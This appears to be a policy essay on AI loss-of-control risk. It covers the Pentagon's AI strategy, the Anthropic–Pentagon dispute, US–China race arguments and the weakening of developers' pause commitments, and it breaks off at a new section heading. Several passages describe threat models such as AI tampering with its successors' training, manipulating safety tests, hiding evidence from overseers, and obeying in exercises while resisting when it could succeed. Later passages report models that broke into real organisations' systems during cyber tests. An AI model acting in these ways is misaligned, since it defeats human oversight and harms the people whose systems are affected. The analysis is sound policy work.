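Hegseth's sentence about "imperfect alignment" is weak evidence of the Pentagon's attitude to misaligned AI, though it could be read as a decision to field such systems. He didn't define alignment, and elsewhere in the memorandum "aligned" means in agreement with policy, as in "aligned with America's AI Action Plan". The sentence also appears in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates, so "imperfect alignment" may only mean that some offices haven't yet agreed on a plan.

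Hegseth instructed the military to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this ability a primary criterion for buying them. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to remove, and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Project leaders must report how fast they deploy AI, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission.

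The memorandum sets no comparable measure of how reliably a system obeys its operators. A passage on "Responsible AI" covers ideological bias and suppliers' limits on lawful use, but not reliability or human control. Yet one of the seven flagship projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (finding and striking targets).

Thirty days may be too short for the military's own tests, since some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The developer will usually have tested the model before release, but a company's tests for office work may reveal little about how an agent behaves under attack.

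The Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy is its third in four years, according to *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (Defense One, 2026), so the preference for speed predates it. The administration has since become somewhat more cautious. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) cites an executive order and a presidential memorandum from June 2026, though both are also meant to speed up adoption.

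### How developers dropped their bans

Between 2024 and 2026, the leading American developers gave up most of their limits on military work. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. That December it announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defence against drones.

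Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google deleted the pledge in February 2025. In a blog post on the new principles, Demis Hassabis and a colleague cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead.

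Anthropic announced in June 2024 that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. By January 2026, its terms for the military also allowed offensive cyber operations.

The old bans restricted how people used AI and had little to do with whether AI would stay under control. A company could supply an army and still do excellent work on misalignment. But the reversals made it harder for any one developer to refuse the military's terms, because the Pentagon could turn to the others. In February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the company's concerns.

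### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, the company worried mainly that AI made possible things that existing law was not written to address.

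At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

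Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording, and wrote that they were "very close here".

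The Pentagon had used two laws, which different courts review, so Anthropic sued twice. The court in California ruled on August 27. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

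| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the court thinks the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
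| Result | The court set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The two courts disagree about the government's motive, but not about what the laws mean. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute, and held that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant under the broader one. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought that even the broader law covers only deliberate subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

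Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned three major panel rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Of the Washington and California designations, only the Washington one stands for now.

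The Pentagon had an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology creates uncertainty in operations. According to Michael, Anthropic had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. A commander under attack could not rely on that. However, the limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them or switch Claude off.

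Neither of the uses at issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a loss of control, though people sometimes cite the dispute as evidence that the military neglects that risk. A drone that chooses its own targets on a general's orders is doing what its users intend, and so is a system that reads millions of Americans' messages for their government. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to train Claude less carefully or to test it less. The dispute is most closely related to the risk that people will hand control over to AI, since lethal autonomous warfare means leaving decisions about killing to a machine, and Anthropic objected partly on the grounds that the machine wasn't reliable enough.

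Some of the arguments in court are more relevant to loss of control. At the Washington hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas called Claude "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both ruled for the Pentagon. But in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If Claude's unpredictability is a reason to remove it from military systems, the same concern applies to any model that replaces it.

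The ruling may also discourage developers from imposing other limits. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. For example, a developer might insist that a person always be able to shut down any agent it supplies to the Pentagon. Under the majority's reading, the secretary might be able to treat that condition as a risk too, although no court has considered such a case.

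Refusing has not ruined Anthropic. Spread over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on all business with military contractors was a much bigger threat. Anthropic presented evidence in court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court found that Hegseth had no authority to impose that ban. The government kept talking to Anthropic about using Mythos for cybersecurity. It has considerable power over its suppliers, but it also needs them, so a company with a model that nobody else can match can refuse its demands without being ruined.

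### Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

American officials often argue that caution at home would let China win. In November 2025, Trump wrote that China would "easily catch us" if the United States kept a patchwork of state AI laws, Asianet Newsable reported. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). After the leaders of several AI companies called for pacing that September, Trump replied that he would not slow AI down, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", Mills reported.

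Anthropic's paper on 2028 makes the argument more carefully. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers). By 2028 it leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, the United States does neither, and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that the Chinese government could then use AI for repression and cyberattacks, and that companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety tests. It argues that a long lead would give democracies "breathing room".

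This is an argument for getting further ahead, and only partly an argument against slowing down. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of that time to work on safety, and a government that believes every month matters may never feel far enough ahead to do so. Anthropic also stands to gain from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors.

Other critics question whether winning the race would give a country a decisive advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that the United States would keep control of an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that the winner takes everything, because recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at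 about a tenth of the price. On that view, countries gain more from using AI well than from having the best model, and a few months' lead matters less.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, responds to the China argument by considering only how pacing would affect American security. Pacing would mean running frontier research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. America's research lead is only a few months, and China could erase it by stealing a model. But the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, an advantage that takes years to erode.

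With more compute, a developer can run more experiments and more AI researchers, though with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. The American developer could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its research compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. If it used 57%, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast.

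The compute advantage also applies to using AI. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and each puts half a unit into research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI workers and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the starting advantage lower, at about seven to one, which would still make the final ratio 13 to 1.

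Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies, as competitors, could not. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese developer can get enough chips, and that China had enough to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. On Parrack's figures, pooling would eliminate the leading American developer's advantage if the leading Chinese developer now has less than 29% of China's AI compute. China would still have far fewer chips for everything else, and CSIS expects training a single frontier model to take millions of chips by 2030.

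Export controls might also fail during an American slowdown. Anthropic's paper cites prosecutors' charges that three people diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China, and reports that Chinese companies train models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes American policy as divided between bargaining with China over chips and enforcing the controls strictly, with something in between more likely than either. The argument that the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on its compute advantage, and therefore on these controls.

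A third danger is that the United States would misjudge its lead and fall behind. If it halved its research speed while China continued at full speed, a six-month lead would last a year. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. If that slowed China's progress by a quarter, the lead would last two years. American officials would have to watch Chinese progress closely and be ready to speed up again, but Chinese developers could hide their best models.

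Even if competition with China is a good reason not to slow AI development, it is a poor reason to spend little on safety research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set the United States back perhaps 1–2% in the race. Parrack's figures imply a similarly small effect. If a developer raised safety's share of R&D compute from 6% to 12%, the compute left for other research would fall by about 6%. That research would slow by about 3%, a delay of less than two weeks over a year.

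### Chinese policy on loss of control

Chinese authorities have written about loss of control more explicitly than the Pentagon has in its strategy. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, whose list of future risks included AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. The committee made preventing loss of control one of the principles in a second version in September 2025. Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

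The framework is only guidance, and China's binding rules deal mostly with other matters. Companies must assess the safety of chatbots they offer to the public, but loss of control isn't among the 31 risks listed in a 2024 standard for these assessments. The listed risks include content that offends socialist values, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The rules also exempt models that a developer uses only in its own research, where some of the most serious risks may first appear.

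Seventeen Chinese AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading models for deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, acknowledges that more Chinese researchers now worry about safety, but says Chinese companies' safety practices lag behind American ones. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests made with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. That test is about misuse, and a model that readily helps criminals may still be easy for its owner to control. The missing evaluations are more relevant to loss of control, though a developer can test its models without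 publishing the results. Anthropic also says that the Chinese military has bought AI systems and has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

If Chinese leaders believe what their officials write, they have a reason to accept limits that also bind the United States. Anthropic thinks talks with China would go best when the United States has a large lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently behind. Both may be right. A large lead gives the United States more to bargain with, but trying to make that lead permanent would remove China's reason to sign.

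### Weapons that obey

Armed forces have their own reasons to pay for AI they can control. A weapon that doesn't respond to commands may kill their own soldiers, start an unintended war or fail when they need it most, so they can tolerate fewer errors than chatbot users can. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, required rigorous testing and designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon's research agency DARPA has funded work on making learning systems safe since at least 2017. Even Michael's memorandum against Anthropic dwelt on the danger of relying on a model that might have hidden biases or stop working during an operation.

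This is a serious argument, and military funding is probably more useful for keeping AI under control than one would expect from the Pentagon's strategy alone. Methods for checking that an agent follows orders under attack could also help civilian developers, if the military shared them.

Commanders want nuclear weapons always to work when the president orders it and never to work otherwise, and these two aims conflict. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to some of its weapons to prevent unauthorised use. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the Air Force put readiness ahead of safety even though it understood the danger.

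AI intensifies the conflict between military advantage and safety. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire can't attack when the enemy jams its radio, so an army that expects jamming has a reason to let its drones fire without permission. Faster enemy systems also leave people less time to review decisions. Commanders may therefore give up some control over each weapon, even though they would all prefer to keep it.

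Field trials, like customers' complaints, reveal only the failures that show up in use. Soldiers will notice a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle, but not a system that obeys in every exercise and would resist only when it could succeed. Spending on making systems obey therefore helps most with the ordinary failures that armies already know how to look for.

Military buyers also want systems that an enemy can't shut down. They pay for spare communication links, backup power and software that recovers from a cyberattack, all of which could make it harder for the owner to stop a system that has gone wrong. Engineers can add a shutdown code that only the owner knows, but an enemy who steals it can disable the whole force, so commanders have a reason to leave it out.

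## Promises to stop, and how they were rewritten

From 2023 onward, several frontier developers made promises, called pause commitments, to stop training or releasing a model if it became too dangerous for their existing safeguards. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened theirs.

### How a safety framework works

Companies make these promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, other companies promised to publish frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published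 one. Six others had promised to but had not, including Mistral in France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China.

Suppose a company worries that its models could help amateurs make biological weapons. It sets a threshold, for example that a model can guide a biology student through most of the work, and tests each new model against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company needs safeguards of a stated strength, such as filters that stop at least 99 in 100 attempts to get dangerous advice. Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead with training or release.

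A pause commitment requires a company that can't meet its own standard to stop until it can. Without one, the company may carry on with weaker safeguards or lower the standard.

Real frameworks are much vaguer than this example. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Most described their thresholds with terms like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift would qualify. Companies have some excuse, because the science of testing models is young and they are writing rules for capabilities that don't exist yet. But outsiders can't easily show that a company has broken a promise this vague.

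### Loss of control in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, and the other two are relevant to loss of control.

An AI system crosses one of these two thresholds if people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic is mainly concerned about systems that AI companies use internally. Such a system could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe.

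The other threshold concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider it crossed if AI makes two years' progress in one and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows 9-fold, so two years' progress in one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

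For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that any developer whose systems could commit sabotage make a strong argument that those systems won't. Anthropic itself plans to describe its systems' capabilities, their tendencies and its monitoring in regular risk reports. It expects to meet the stricter industry standard too, but doesn't guarantee it, because future systems may be able to detect and manipulate tests.

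The difference is larger for automated research. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. It recommends that the industry go further by restricting what even a company's chief executive can do with its models and by protecting those models against the most capable attackers. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI may be doing much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, and may be good at hiding evidence.

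Anthropic's chief executive has the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and development can continue, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which examined version 3.2 of the policy, from April. A Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it is unclear whether either body could veto a decision. Both bodies must approve a decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create similar risks anyway. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

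OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all keep final release decisions inside the company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee can reverse the leaders' decision. Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process, and its framework doesn't specify what power the board has over releases. Google DeepMind leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or body.

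### Old and new wording

The Future of Life Institute compared successive versions of the four companies' frameworks.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it can't follow the required safety procedures (2023) | Delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | "Halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (April 2025) |
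| Google DeepMind | "We would put on hold further deployment or development" (version 1.0) | A response "may involve" a hold (version 2.0), then no commitment to one (versions 3.0 and 3.1) |
| Meta | Stop development at the Critical threshold, and don't release at the High threshold | "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" (April 2026) |

All four changes make it easier for a company to continue, but some restraints remain. OpenAI still promises to halt development at its highest danger level. It also says it will relax its requirements only if doing so doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind still requires an internal body to find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model to the public. The revision that removed Meta's promise to stop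 also added loss of control to the dangers the company tests for.

Anthropic's old promise was also weaker than it looked. The company described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Stelling and colleagues point out that this version also said the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer built equally dangerous models without them. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier developed the framework for judging neglectedness, led the work on version 3.0. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. He admitted that people could easily have read the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

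Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for the change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI's clause is based on similar reasoning, since a rival's release changes how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 that some safeguards would do little for society unless the whole industry adopted them. Meta's new wording instead implies that a company can safely keep developing even a very dangerous model if it takes enough precautions.

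One of the institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The dates don't support this very well. OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's change, and Google DeepMind had also dropped its promise before it. Of the four companies, only Meta weakened its commitment afterwards. Competitive pressure on all of them is a more likely explanation than Anthropic's bad example, though that example may have made it easier for Meta to follow.

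### Whether stopping alone would help

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

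The argument that a careful developer would increase the total risk by pausing could be right in some cases. Suppose its models add 1 percentage point a year to the risk of catastrophe, and its rivals' models together add 6. If it pauses and its rivals behave as before, the total falls from 7 to 6. But its rivals' models could become more dangerous, because its safety research may have been helping them or its presence may have given them a reason to take care. The pause increases the total risk only if the rivals' 6 points grow by more than 1 point.

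A short pause probably wouldn't have such a large effect, because the company could keep studying the models it already had. A pause of several years might, since its researchers would be working on models far less capable than the most dangerous ones. Anthropic's reason is therefore a much better argument against stopping indefinitely than against stopping for a few months to finish a safeguard.

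The argument that stopping achieves little if rivals continue works better for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, withholding an equally capable one protects few people. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company any less likely to lose control of its own model. Suppose two developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model with disastrous results. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, and it falls to 5% if either developer stops.

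The benefit of stopping alone shrinks as more companies take the same risk. With ten companies, the chance of disaster is about 40%, and if one stops, it falls only to 37%. Each company could truthfully say that stopping alone would make little difference, although together they create the whole risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could decline across the industry if companies measure their risk against their competitors'.

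Gan's model of three competing developers supports the same conclusion, since a developer that slowed down alone achieved only about a quarter of what all three could achieve together. However, the developers in the model are equally careful, so it leaves out the harm that Anthropic fears from losing an unusually careful developer.

Anthropic's old policy made an exception in case a rival had dangerous models and weak safeguards. The company could have kept its promise in all other circumstances. Instead, it now commits to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, and it decides for itself what counts as significant. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic as having the strongest model, so the condition may well have been met then. But a company whose lead is worth a lot of money has an obvious reason to decide that the lead is too small to justify a delay.

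According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic argues that separating its own plans from the ideal response lets it be more honest about danger. This is a real advantage, since admitting a problem in a risk report is more useful than having a strict rule that nobody applies. But Anthropic could also have addressed the incentive by letting an outside evaluator decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

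Anthropic has also adopted some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Several of its rivals take a similar position. Future of Life Institute researchers note that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for being able to slow or pause development. But each wanted the others to stop at the same time, and none committed to going first. They also didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

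Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep their word while neither pauses. Such promises could still make an agreement easier to reach once someone can check compliance. An unconditional promise could start a slowdown without an agreement if rivals believed it, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Events give Anthropic's side some support. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks after Anthropic did, but later loosened their promises to stop despite Anthropic's example. A commitment that a company could revise at any time may never have been convincing enough to change a rival's plans. A company can also stop without having promised to, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August 2026.

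The changes are some of the best evidence that competition affects how developers treat dangerous models. In most of the earlier cases, outsiders had to infer this from theoretical models of racing companies or from anonymous staff. Anthropic has explained publicly that it gave up a safety commitment because rivals might not match it. We can't conclude from this how much the company spends on safety or how well it tests its models, and a company under less pressure might also have revised an old policy for other reasons.

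### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They could choose how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

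The existential safety grade is the most relevant to loss of control. It covers a company's published strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
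| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

These grades are from the scorecard in the full report. The summary states that no company exceeds a C− in existential safety, which is true but makes the best grade sound higher than the D+ that Anthropic and OpenAI received. One passage of the report also lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C+, but the scorecard lists it as a C.

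The overall grade depends little on loss of control, because existential safety makes up only a sixth of it. If every reviewer had given Anthropic an F in that area, its overall grade would still have been a C+. Companies got low grades in that area more for lacking plans than for lacking research. The institute's researchers counted 46 relevant safety publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. But they found no explicit strategy at any of the three for keeping very advanced AI under control, and none of the nine companies had published a numerical limit on the chance of losing control. One reviewer called Anthropic's plans "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another argued that "detection is not prevention" and so questioned the companies' reliance on tools for detecting problems inside a model.

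The report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approach danger thresholds. All four have also relaxed their limits on military work. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the reviewers, said in a comment published with the Future of Life Institute's results that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the new wording, which still requires safeguards but lets companies proceed in some circumstances where they had promised to stop.

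The institute is not a neutral judge. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and its panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI. The panel had no prominent sceptic such as Narayanan or Kapoor. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that thinks such a ban is unwise can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine companies did.

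These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding on pause commitments. A sceptical panel might have given Anthropic a B for existential safety, reasoning that a company doesn't yet need a plan for controlling superintelligence. But anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework and see that the company removed a promise to pause.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It publishes its models' weights, so businesses can build in the safety controls they need, and it argues that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone. The complaint is reasonable for indicators that reward a developer for keeping control of its model after release, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. A pause commitment also matters more for open models, because a developer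 can't take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them.

The grades for Chinese companies need similar caution. Binding rules and government standards shape these companies' conduct more than voluntary promises do, so an American-style framework is a poor test of how careful they are. The institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation, but they still had little to grade when a company had published nothing.

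The reviewers could mostly see only what companies chose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' statements and that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety. A company would get a bad grade if it kept excellent safeguards secret, and might get a good one if it published an impressive plan and ignored it.

### Scoring frameworks line by line

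Stelling and colleagues, all of whom worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored only the text of the twelve frameworks, not research papers or model tests. Their 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, setting limits, applying safeguards and governance. They scored commitments from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm wording ("we will") more credit than discretionary wording ("we may"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

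Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers expected a young industry to fall short of practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades, often by learning from accidents. The scores don't measure how safe an AI company is compared with an airline.

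A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best commitments together would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Appointing an executive to oversee risk or hiring an external auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, though better tests for deception may. G42, for example, had committed to annual external audits, while seven companies scored zero for internal audits. Because technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the governance gap, the gap is fairly good evidence that many developers put less effort into governance than they could.

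Safeguards against loss of control were among the weakest parts of the frameworks. One set of criteria covered how a company would show that a model wouldn't cause harm even if it could get around other protections. The median score on these was 6%, and the best was OpenAI's 30%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. That fits the reviewers' complaint about missing plans, though a company may be right not to promise a method that doesn't exist yet.

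No company in the study scored above 50% for its policy on halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score, though xAI's promise was heavily hedged. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the change in February 2026. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the halting policies that earned them those scores.

The two assessments agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest frameworks, but the assessments are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute based its framework indicators on SaferAI's and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers gave the grades. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, a possible conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose. The assessments disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. The text of Meta's framework did slightly better because its commitments were more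 explicit, but the institute also credited Google DeepMind for research and testing.

Scoring companies on their promises can reward them for making ones they won't keep. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks as written, so a firm commitment received the same score whether or not the company followed it. They give xAI as an example of a company whose practice differed from its documents. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without reporting its test results, despite having committed to share them. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after releasing Grok 4.

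## How companies responded when their models got out of bounds

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could then see how the companies behaved as well as what they promised. How quickly each company noticed, told the public and changed its methods is evidence of how much attention it was paying.

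The damage from these events was limited, and people could still shut the models down, so none was a catastrophic loss of control. All were probably deviations on the severity scale of Stix and colleagues. They also happened under unusual conditions. To test how well a model can hack, a developer switches off many of the safeguards in the version customers use and runs the model on computers that are supposed to be sealed off from the outside world.

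### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

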